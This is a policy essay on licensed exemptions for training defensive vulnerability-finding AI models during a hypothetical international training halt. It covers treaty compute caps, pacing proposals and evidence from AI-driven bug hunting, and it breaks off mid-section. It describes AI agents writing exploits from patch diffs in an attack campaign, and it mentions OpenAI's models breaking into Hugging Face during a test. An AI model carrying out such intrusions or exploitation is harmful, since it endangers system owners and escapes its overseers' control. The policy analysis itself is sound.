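# Licensed exemptions for training defensive cyber models during an international AI training halt

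## What a training halt would forbid, and where an exemption would fit

An international halt on AI training is an agreement among states to stop the training of AI models above a stated limit, for a set period or until some condition holds. No such halt exists. Researchers have drafted one in treaty form, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, suggested ways to limit the pace of development. A halt would keep developers from building more dangerous models, but it would also stop the training of models that find software flaws so that someone can repair them. A licensed exemption, which some drafts call a carveout, is one way to address that side effect. An authority (the licensing body) permits an organisation (the licensee) to carry out training that the halt otherwise forbids, case by case and under conditions.

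The activities the licence would have to permit depend on how the drafters of the halt define a few technical terms.

### Training, post-training and FLOP

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer combines with an input, such as a question or a piece of code, to produce an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the first and most general phase, a program feeds the model text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions over enough text, the model has broad knowledge and some ability to reason.

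Post-training is any further training of a model after its initial training. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Reinforcement learning suits the search for software flaws because a computer can often check whether a suspected flaw is real. An organisation that wanted a defensive cyber model would therefore probably post-train a capable general model, which costs far less than training one from scratch. Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its weights. A halt on training would mostly not restrict inference, so defenders could keep using the models they already had.

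The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the length of the run in seconds, reduced somewhat because chips never work at full speed throughout. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to forestall AI far beyond human ability. It gives the example of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half of their top speed, these chips would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, about 73 days for 10^23, and two years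 for 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name and copies in whatever a visitor types without checking the length. A visitor who types 500 characters overwrites whatever is stored next to the name, and by choosing the characters carefully, he can make the computer run his own commands. Input that does this is called an exploit. The repair, called a patch, may be a single added line of code that rejects long names.

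A patch protects only the people who install it. Once someone discovers a flaw, defenders hurry to close it and attackers hurry to use it, so who finds it first matters a great deal. A defensive cyber model would find flaws before attackers do and, ideally, write the patches too. But attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way, which causes most of the difficulty in exempting such a model from a training halt.

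### Two ways to write a halt

A drafter can put the limit on what goes into training or on what comes out of it.

Under a compute cap, states forbid any training run above a certain number of FLOP, whatever the model is for. The great advantage of this rule is that everyone can apply it before training starts, because a developer knows the planned size of a run and inspectors can compare the declared figure with the chips on site. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Compute is a rough proxy for danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, so after two years a run at the cap would match one that had once taken nine times as much compute. Finke (2026), in *International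 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly argues that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a cap. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research.

The alternative is a capability trigger, which starts or tightens the halt once models reach some dangerous ability. Offensive cyber skill is an obvious candidate. A rule might forbid further training after a model has shown that it can break into well-defended systems without human help. Such a rule targets the danger directly and does not restrict harmless large models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, similarly defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being in a jurisdiction. The weakness is that testers can only measure an ability a model already has,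 so the dangerous model exists by the time the rule takes effect. Governments must then police its use as well as the training of its successors. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason for stopping early.

The choice matters a lot for a defensive exemption. A compute cap forbids a defensive cyber model because of its size, not its purpose. The licensing body has to decide whether one more large run is tolerable, and it can ask whether a vulnerability finder is narrow enough to be safe, just as it would for a model that drives cars. The answer may well differ between the two.

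If states halted training because models had become too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, a licence to make a model better at finding them would permit the ability that triggered the halt. A smaller training run would not help, because the halt would forbid any run that produces this ability, whatever its size. A car-driving model would come nowhere near this ability and would need no exemption. An applicant training a defensive cyber model would have to base its case on something other than the model's skill, such as who may use the model and what happens to the flaws it finds.

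A halt of this second kind comes into force only when strong offensive models already exist, which is also when software owners most need help. That strengthens the case for the exemption as well as the case against it, and neither cancels the other. A drafter who chooses such a trigger should expect the argument over cyber defence to start on the first day.

### The draft agreement, clause by clause

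The treaty text by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, uses the compute cap. The United States and China lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which other states may later join. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work and would license any exemption. The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It lists cyber attack among the dangers of advanced AI, but cyber attack does not trigger the halt.

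Articles II and IV contain the limits. The authors describe their numbers as best guesses, open to revision in negotiation.

| Size of the run | Pre-training a new model | Post-training any model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Prior report, consent of US and Chinese inspectors, listed techniques only | Same conditions |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Same conditions | Forbidden |
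| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The ban at 10^24 is set a little below the size of the strong models of mid-2025 and is intended as a buffer against progress in methods. Reaching that limit on the sixteen-chip machine described above would take at least two years, and Article V requires states to put any larger cluster in a declared and monitored facility.

The limit on post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, and is meant to prevent large modifications to existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and the developers of many had published the weights. No treaty can stop people from running those models, but it can stop large modifications to them, so the draft counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. This is the limit that a defensive cyber project would most likely reach. A project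 could post-train an old model with up to 10^22 FLOP unsupervised and up to 10^23 FLOP under inspection, so it would need an exemption only to use more than 10^23. The treaty text does not show whether any defender needs that much.

A state must report each training run of 10^22 FLOP or more before it starts, and submit the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP for review. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body may ask for copies of the model at any stage and order a pause if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors".

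These rules would fit a cyber model poorly. Its training data might well include unpatched flaws. Under the draft's safeguards for sensitive data, staff see it only under supervision, each access is logged, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. However, Article X obliges the Technical Body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. A licensee would therefore have to expect both governments to find out some of what its model had learned. The power to pause is also a problem, because a model that found vulnerabilities as its licence intended would worry anyone testing for dangerous skills.

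Training runs above 10^22 may use only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body keeps and can amend. Inspectors check the training code against the list. Its purpose is to keep new and more efficient methods out of permitted training, and Article IV makes no exception for carveouts. A licensee with a better way of training a model to find flaws would apparently have to get the method added to the list, and every other developer could then use it.

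A defensive exemption would have to rest on paragraph 4, which lets the Technical Body authorise carveouts for particular activities. The draft lists medical technology, self-driving vehicles and model safety tests as examples, followed by "other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". Cyber defence is not among the examples. A carveout may either allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight or give a presumption of approval to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a carveout.

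The closing phrase might cover a defensive cyber run. The list is open and the judgement belongs to one official, the Director-General, who could declare such a run safe on the wording alone. The surrounding text gives this reading some support. Article VIII, on restricted research, does not restrict research for specific applications as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities, and the paper describes medicine, climate modelling and robotics for particular tasks favourably.

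But lawyers commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed ones, and a vulnerability finder is different from the listed examples. Training a model to drive better does not make it better at attacking anything, and a safety evaluation is supposed to measure abilities without adding any. A model that finds flaws in software must understand code deeply, and skill with code is close to what the drafters fear most, the automation of AI research. On this second reading, the applicant would have to prove safety without relying on the examples. This reading seems more natural, though the drafters could remove the doubt with two words.

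Paragraph 4 also omits the separate limit on post-training, mentioning only runs above the general ban and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A project that post-trained an existing model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would fall in the band where the Technical Body may presume approval, but would also use five times the compute that the post-training limit allows. The general power to authorise carveouts probably covers such a project, since a body that can permit a run above 10^24 can presumably permit a smaller one. Still, the wording fits post-training worst, and that is the most common form of defensive cyber training. The paragraph has no criteria for applicants, no time limit on permission, and no procedure for withdrawing it. The proposal leaves much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later.

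In theory, Article III offers another route. It lets the Director-General change the FLOP limits immediately for thirty days if a delay would pose a security risk, after which each member of the Executive Council has a veto. This power is presumably meant for lowering the limits, but someone might try to use it to raise them during a wave of cyber attacks. A higher limit would apply to everybody, whereas a carveout would at least confine the permission to one activity.

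This wording matters because of the consequences of training without a licence. Under Article II, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Article XII then permits other states, as a last resort after measures such as sanctions, to take "Protective Actions", which may include cyber operations to sabotage the project and military strikes on the hardware. Without an exemption, the presumption would also apply to a company or ministry that ran an oversized training job to secure its power grid.

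### What other proposals contain

Finke's paper is about relaxing a halt, which differs from granting a licensed exemption because it raises the compute cap for all developers at once. He assumes a cap much like the one above, signed by the NATO states and China, and asks under what conditions the parties should raise it. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start of that period specifies when development can safely resume. Exemptions are still relevant to relaxation, because he counts society's resilience to stronger cyber attacks among the kinds of progress that might justify it. Defensive training under licence could speed up that progress and so shorten the halt. He also warns that companies with money at stake will work to satisfy a relaxation condition whatever its intent, and there is no reason to think they would treat the conditions of an exemption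 differently.

OpenAI's proposals are the ones that came nearest to practical politics in 2026. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, took employees through three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed. A public one appeared on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a common yardstick of progress that is neither FLOP nor a test of dangerous skills. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity is the average, over a long text that the model has not seen, of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

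L = −(1/N) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N]

Lower values mean better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 37 per cent, and a value of 0.80 means about 45 per cent. Pachocki's post, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once OpenAI's models fell below 0.8. He proposes that developers commit to staying within shared limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

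Perplexity is a general measure, but on Pachocki's own account strong cyber skill arrived within a particular range of it, so a limit in that range would act in part as a cyber trigger. The proposed limit covers only pre-training, however. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version in which developers train no model of lower perplexity for some months, and notes that post-training could continue. A defender could then post-train the strongest existing model to find vulnerabilities without needing an exemption, and so could an attacker with access to its weights.

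The size of this gap depends on how much post-training can add. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pre-trained models already suffice for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour the limit as a first standard on which others could build. If they are right about post-training, a durable halt will have to restrict it, which will again raise the question of an exemption for defensive models.

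They raise two further problems that bear on licensing. A developer can game the measure, because a model that never produces the letter Z is infinitely bad at predicting ordinary text but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki's post also does not specify who would judge whether a company has crossed the line, which leaves nobody to permit a company to cross it.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. According to InfoCom's Greek article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they proposed adjustable limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, and a duty on companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments might play. The second proposal resembles a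 licence in that a company must show safeguards before proceeding, but it applies to every model and gives defensive work no special treatment.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises five principles for American legislation published by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include a risk assessment before each new training run and mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, with cybersecurity among the main concerns. A regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Under these principles, cyber skill counts against a model, and the summary mentions no separate path for models intended for defence.

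No known proposal for a halt names defensive cyber training as an exemption. This finding is weak because several of the schemes are only weeks or months old, and the three that Altman discussed internally with his staff are known publicly only from a press report. Some draft may contain a clause on cyber defence. The evidence is stronger that the one full treaty text with a carveout clause does not include cyber defence among its examples, and that public debate in late 2026 has focused on how to measure progress and who should stop.

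### The politics in late 2026

American and Chinese officials were holding talks on AI in late 2026, but neither government had committed to slowing down. Some members of Congress have called for a pause. Democrats made sweeping gains in the November midterm elections, and lawmakers have discussed a dedicated Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, The Straits Times reported. President Donald Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, so he will probably clash with the incoming Congress, and a treaty to halt training is unlikely.

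The pressure to slow down has come mostly from inside the industry. According to Lifland and colleagues, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Company leaders made their own commitments in September, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back some training. Such commitments bind only the companies that make them, and no company can license another.

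Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Lifland and colleagues suggest that domestic regulation may have to come before international coordination. That order would change a defensive exemption considerably. Under the draft treaty, an American project to train a vulnerability finder needs China's inspectors to consent and China's government not to veto it, and a Chinese project needs the same from the United States. Under a purely American rule, an American agency could grant the licence alone. Because foreign developers would be under no halt, it would be easier to argue that the model was needed for defence, but people abroad would find it harder to believe that it would be used only for defence.

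## Deciding whether cyber defence needs newly trained models

Whether the licence is granted by one agency or agreed between two rival governments, the first question should be whether defenders need a new model. Existing models would keep running during a halt, so an applicant can't justify training a new one just by showing that AI finds many vulnerabilities. It has to show that a new model would protect software that existing models would leave exposed, even if defenders ran those models for longer, gave them better tools and hired more people to act on the results. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, applied a comparable test of need to some of its exemptions.

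Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers write a patch, and users install it. The licensing body should therefore count the extra patches that users would install because of the new model, giving most weight to patches for flaws that attackers would have used. The published figures are mostly counts of flaws found, and many come from companies that sell the models.

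### What AI has found for defenders

The largest count comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had withheld this frontier model from the public because it feared misuse. After about a month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the false-alarm rate was better than that of human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

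These numbers are hard to use in a need test. Anthropic held back the details until users had installed the patches, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking the total. The tenfold gain also has no clear baseline. If a partner previously searched by hand, its gain reflects the benefit of using any AI, but the licensing body wants to know how much a newer model improves on an older one.

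Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, comes closest to giving that comparison. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account that a scan with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and a later scan with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla searched largely the same code only months apart, and the newer model produced twelve times as many fixes. This is the best evidence for new training so far, but it is not a controlled experiment. The two scans may have differed in how much code they covered and how much computing they used, and Mozilla's engineers had been practising since February.

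The security technologist Bruce Schneier rejects the general conclusion. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security, he calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and he objects to Anthropic's refusal to release its data. His post is brief and contains no comparison of its own, so it hardly outweighs Mozilla's figures. But Anthropic concedes part of his point, writing that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. The gap is wider in exploitation. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reports Anthropic's success rates for autonomous exploits as 72.4 per cent for Mythos and almost zero for Opus 4.6.

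Mythos is also the wrong kind of model for the comparison because it is a general frontier model, which is what a halt is meant to stop developers from training. A licence would more probably cover post-training for security work, and there is less evidence that this helps. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's specialised cyber model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, against 81.8 per cent for the standard GPT-5.5. The specialised model therefore failed about a fifth less often, which is a real but modest gain. Reproducing a known vulnerability is also a different task from discovering an unknown one. OpenAI recommends that most approved defenders start with its general models, and keeps the purpose-trained ones for a separate tier of access.

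A general model with a good prompt can still find very serious flaws. In July 2026 researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber found a way to take over sites running WordPress, the widely used publishing software, without a password. Their report, *wp2shell* (2026), describes the flaw as the first of its kind in the core of WordPress for almost a decade. Finding it took about $25 of computing and ten hours of running GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, according to the report. The researcher, Adam Kues, did no training. CyberInsider reports that he adapted a prompt designed to set several AI agents to work on hard mathematical problems, and told the model not to look at change logs or compare patches online. If $25 can buy such a result, defenders probably still have a lot to gain from the models they already have.

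### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An applicant would most likely cite the emergency in the autumn of 2026 involving PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, asked the security firm Calif for an audit, and Calif began on 30 July using OpenAI's tools. On 11 August one of Calif's researchers identified an exploitable flaw, as did OpenAI's researchers. The maintainers released patches on 21 October.

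PHP had two memory flaws. In the first, a web request uses up the memory PHP has set aside for it. PHP stops partway through writing its internal records of the request, and its clean-up routine then processes the incomplete records as if they were valid. In the second, PHP keeps a reference to memory it has already released, and a later request may use whatever is now stored there. An attacker who carefully arranges that memory can run commands on the server. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) describes a demonstrated attack that succeeds on one common set-up before any of the website's own code runs.

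The frequent press claim that AI discovered these flaws is only half right, because the researchers and their models built a working attack out of a weakness that was already known. The Foundation had known of it since at least 2024, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). The competing fixes all had drawbacks, and the Foundation blamed the delay on its security team's decision process and a lack of resources. Sagi Tzadik of the security firm Wiz told WIRED, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, that the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one." Once the researchers had a working attack, the repair became everyone's top priority.

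An attacker could also have found the flaws. Wiz discovered both independently, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports, so three teams made much the same findings within weeks. Tom's Hardware objects that the flaws were effectively harmless because nobody could have exploited them without AI, which would be persuasive if only defenders had capable models.

The case gives an applicant only limited support, because Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model that OpenAI offers to defenders, and needed no specially trained successor. The work also needed experts. Calif's Ryan Austin warned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts", and Wiz, quoted in Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities*, said that one of its researchers had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. An applicant could fairly answer that GPT-5.6 Sol was a new model,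 and that a halt at the start of 2026 would have left Calif with a weaker one. It is unknown whether the weaker model would have failed, but this could be tested at little cost.

### The patching bottleneck

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. According to the company's figures, few of the findings had led to patches by 22 May 2026.

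| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Checked and found to be real | 1,587 |
| Checked and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

The last two rows partly reflect the date, because software companies conventionally give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained. Anthropic also said that some maintainers had asked it to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches, and that a serious bug took two weeks to fix on average. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects. It also found that security reports to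 curl, a data-transfer tool that much other software uses, had doubled in a year.

The backlog was still there about five months after the launch, when Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, went through Anthropic's public ledger for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger, with 202 marked as fixed and 245 withdrawn. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421 patches. Garrity could not resolve the discrepancy, but even 421 is under 2 per cent of the findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude marked 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities matter, so it gains when the AI companies' own rankings look poor, but anyone can check the ledger.

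Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws in one release. Anthropic says businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says they were this fast largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. So the value of a better vulnerability finder depends heavily on who will fix the flaws it finds.

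A small calculation with invented numbers makes this exact. Suppose that a body of software contains 1,000 serious flaws, of which existing models can find 600 and a newly trained model 800. Let C be the number that maintainers can fix in the period of the licence. Maintainers can fix neither more flaws than they know about nor more than they have time for, so the gain from the new model is

gain = min(800, C) − min(600, C)

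If C is 500, the gain is zero, because the old model already finds more flaws than the maintainers can fix. If C is 700, they can fix all 600 flaws the old model finds or 700 of the 800 the new model finds, so the gain is 100. The gain reaches its full 200 only when C is at least 800. Most open-source projects currently seem to be in the first situation, and a company like Mozilla in the last.

The formula treats all flaws as equal, but attackers use only a small share of them. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 per cent of vulnerabilities (*'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). Suppose attackers would use 50 of the 1,000 flaws. The old model finds about 30 of these and the new one about 40. If maintainers can fix 500 flaws and take the model's findings in random order, they fix about 25 of the dangerous ones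 with either model. If the new model also ranked its findings perfectly, they would fix all 40 that it found, a gain of 15 without fixing more flaws overall. With an equally good ranking of the old model's findings, they would fix 30, so a third of that gain would need no new training. Garrity suspects that Claude's inflated ratings come from generic prompts, which someone with expertise could improve.

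Automated patching could change the calculation more than ranking could, because it raises C itself. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a shift from discovering flaws towards producing patches automatically, including for the Linux kernel. Anthropic now runs a free scanner that sends maintainers a proposed fix with each report (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). An applicant proposing to train a model to write and test patches would have a better claim of need than one proposing to find more flaws. The new model would still have to outperform existing models at the same work.

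The formula also leaves out the risk that someone steals the list of unfixed flaws. With C at 500, the old model leaves 100 known flaws unfixed and the new one leaves 300, and a longer list is more valuable to steal. Details of the PHP flaws leaked on 20 October, and Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the public announcement.

### The race after disclosure

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the software before and after the patch to find the flaw. Computers that still lack the patch then become easier targets.

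GreyNoise (2026), which monitors internet attack traffic, reconstructed one such race. PaperCut, which makes print-management software, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. At 14:44 UTC on 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, set up a workspace and downloaded the advisory along with patched and unpatched copies of the software. His AI agents compared the two versions, wrote exploits and tested them. By 18:39, just under four hours later, he had broken into an organisation in Australia. The next day hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached at least 440 installations at 395 named organisations in 48 countries. The attacker ran a Chinese DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents.

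GreyNoise also recorded that he gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, and that a Cloudflare firewall stopped him completely in at least one case.

PaperCut is an imperfect example of a race that starts with a patch, because attackers were already using both flaws before the company knew of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports this, and also quotes the security firm Huntress, which found that 47 per cent of the roughly 2,500 installations it tracks ran versions too old to have a patch. An applicant can cite the early attacks, because a better model might have found the flaws before the attackers did. The old installations count against the applicant. Their owners would have been exposed whoever found the flaws, and an earlier patch for everyone else would only have shown attackers sooner where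 to look.

Newly trained models do little for defenders in this position. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* argues from the same case for faster containment, narrower remote access and tested recovery rather than indiscriminate patching. Anthropic has made a similar argument about code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a study in which Claude examined 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. Anthropic compares hunting for individual vulnerabilities to the labour of Sisyphus, whereas closing off a stretch of code removes the risk from every flaw in it, including those that no model has found. After Anthropic reported its findings, the developers of OpenSSH, a standard tool for remote access, made about 20 per cent of the code unreachable for users who had not logged in. Existing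 models can do this work, so it is a direct alternative to a licensed training run.

### The defender's window

OpenAI argues for giving defenders the strongest models because of what it calls the Defender's Window, the time between frontier developers having capable models and attackers obtaining equivalents. It says trusted defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws that attackers would later exploit. OpenAI introduced the idea after its own models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is optimistic about this work, saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*).

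Events at PHP support this only in part. In November, PHP 8.5.13 fixed 18 more numbered vulnerabilities, and Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* reports that the PHP team considered some of them as dangerous as the October pair. Even if the stock of vulnerabilities is finite, it may take years to clear, and programmers add to it as they write new code. Daniel expects relief to come mainly from using AI to check software before it is deployed.

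Defenders who already have restricted models such as Mythos keep their lead only until attackers' models catch up. If an international halt binds every developer, attackers stop getting better models too, so that lead lasts longer. A fully effective halt would therefore weaken the case for an exemption, because it would give defenders more time to work through their backlog with the models they have.

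The case for training new defensive models depends on how much attackers can improve despite the halt. Some states may not join, and criminals can download models with published weights and train them further in runs too small for inspectors to notice. Criminals can also improve their attacks without any training. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's investigators found on an unsecured server. It links several existing models, compares software before and after each patch, then writes and launches exploits. Google counted at least 8 previously unknown flaws under attack per month in 2025 and 11 per month in 2026, with 22 in August. GreyNoise cites a finding by the security firm Mandiant that the average time from disclosure to exploitation is now negative, meaning that attackers on average strike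 before a flaw is disclosed. If attackers keep getting faster while defenders' models do not improve, defenders will lose their lead, and licensed training would be a way to restore it.

This argument is serious but proves less than its supporters may think. The attackers in these cases gained speed mainly from software that coordinates ready-made models, and defenders could still build such software during a halt. Defenders would need newly trained models only if attackers obtained models better at finding flaws than any that defenders could run. That could well happen if the halt were imperfectly enforced, and the licensing body would want intelligence about it before granting any exemption.

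Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, reply that attackers may improve faster than defenders can harden the systems at risk. Nearly half of the tracked PaperCut installations, for example, had no patch to install. On this view a stronger vulnerability finder is dangerous even when responsible people use it, because attackers may gain the same ability in months while schools and hospitals take years to replace old software. The argument is stronger against general progress in AI, which reaches everybody, than against a single model that a few vetted organisations use to repair their own code, provided that nobody steals it.

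### A trial that would settle the question

A fairly cheap experiment could establish the facts behind much of this disagreement. Someone could give Opus 4.6 the Firefox code from before the 271 fixes, with today's tools and the same computing budget that Mythos had but no internet access, and count how many of the 271 flaws it finds. If it found 230, the twelvefold gain would owe little to new training, but if it found 40, the applicant would have strong evidence that a new model is needed. Someone could run the same test on the PHP code of July 2026 with a model older than GPT-5.6 Sol. These models predate the fixes, so they cannot have learned the answers in training.

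A second experiment would show whether defenders could simply run an existing model for longer. Two independent runs on the same code give an estimate of how many flaws the model can find in total. If the first run finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

If the runs find 60 and 50 flaws, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. The two runs together have found 80, so further runs should find at least 20 more. Some flaws are easier to find than others and tend to turn up in both runs, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. While existing models can still find many more flaws, and especially while maintainers cannot keep up with them, the licensing body has little reason to approve a new model.

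These experiments concern past models, and the applicant's model does not exist yet. But the draft treaty's limits on post-training would let an applicant train one small version at 10^22 FLOP and another at 10^23 without any exemption, and measure what the tenfold increase adds before asking for more. The trial should count patches that maintainers accept and users install, so the applicant would have to name the people who will write them. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) suggests what such people can do. The foundation scanned more than 300 popular packages, contacted the maintainers or found others to help, and turned hundreds of potential findings into nearly a hundred fixes.

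Neither the applicant nor a company that sells models should run the trial. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be a plausible candidate because it has no product to sell. Techzine, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that Anthropic has given ENISA access to Mythos, so the agency could compare that restricted model with public ones on the same code.

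## Telling defensive from offensive training

An applicant that has established the need must also show that its proposed training run is defensive. The licensing body cannot judge this from the subject matter, because defenders and attackers start from the same flaws and do much of the same work on them. It therefore has to know where their work diverges and whether training can stop before that point.

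### One memory error, from discovery to patch

Suppose a photo program that opens image files from strangers has the same kind of flaw as the program that reserved space for a 64-character name. Each file starts with a header that contains the picture's width and height. The program uses those two numbers to reserve memory, then copies in all the picture data, and any excess overwrites whatever is stored next to the picture.

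Someone finds the flaw by reading the code and noticing that one part of the file sets the size of the reserved space and another part sets the amount copied. To do this, defenders and attackers need the same understanding of where outside data enters the program and what the programmer assumed about it.

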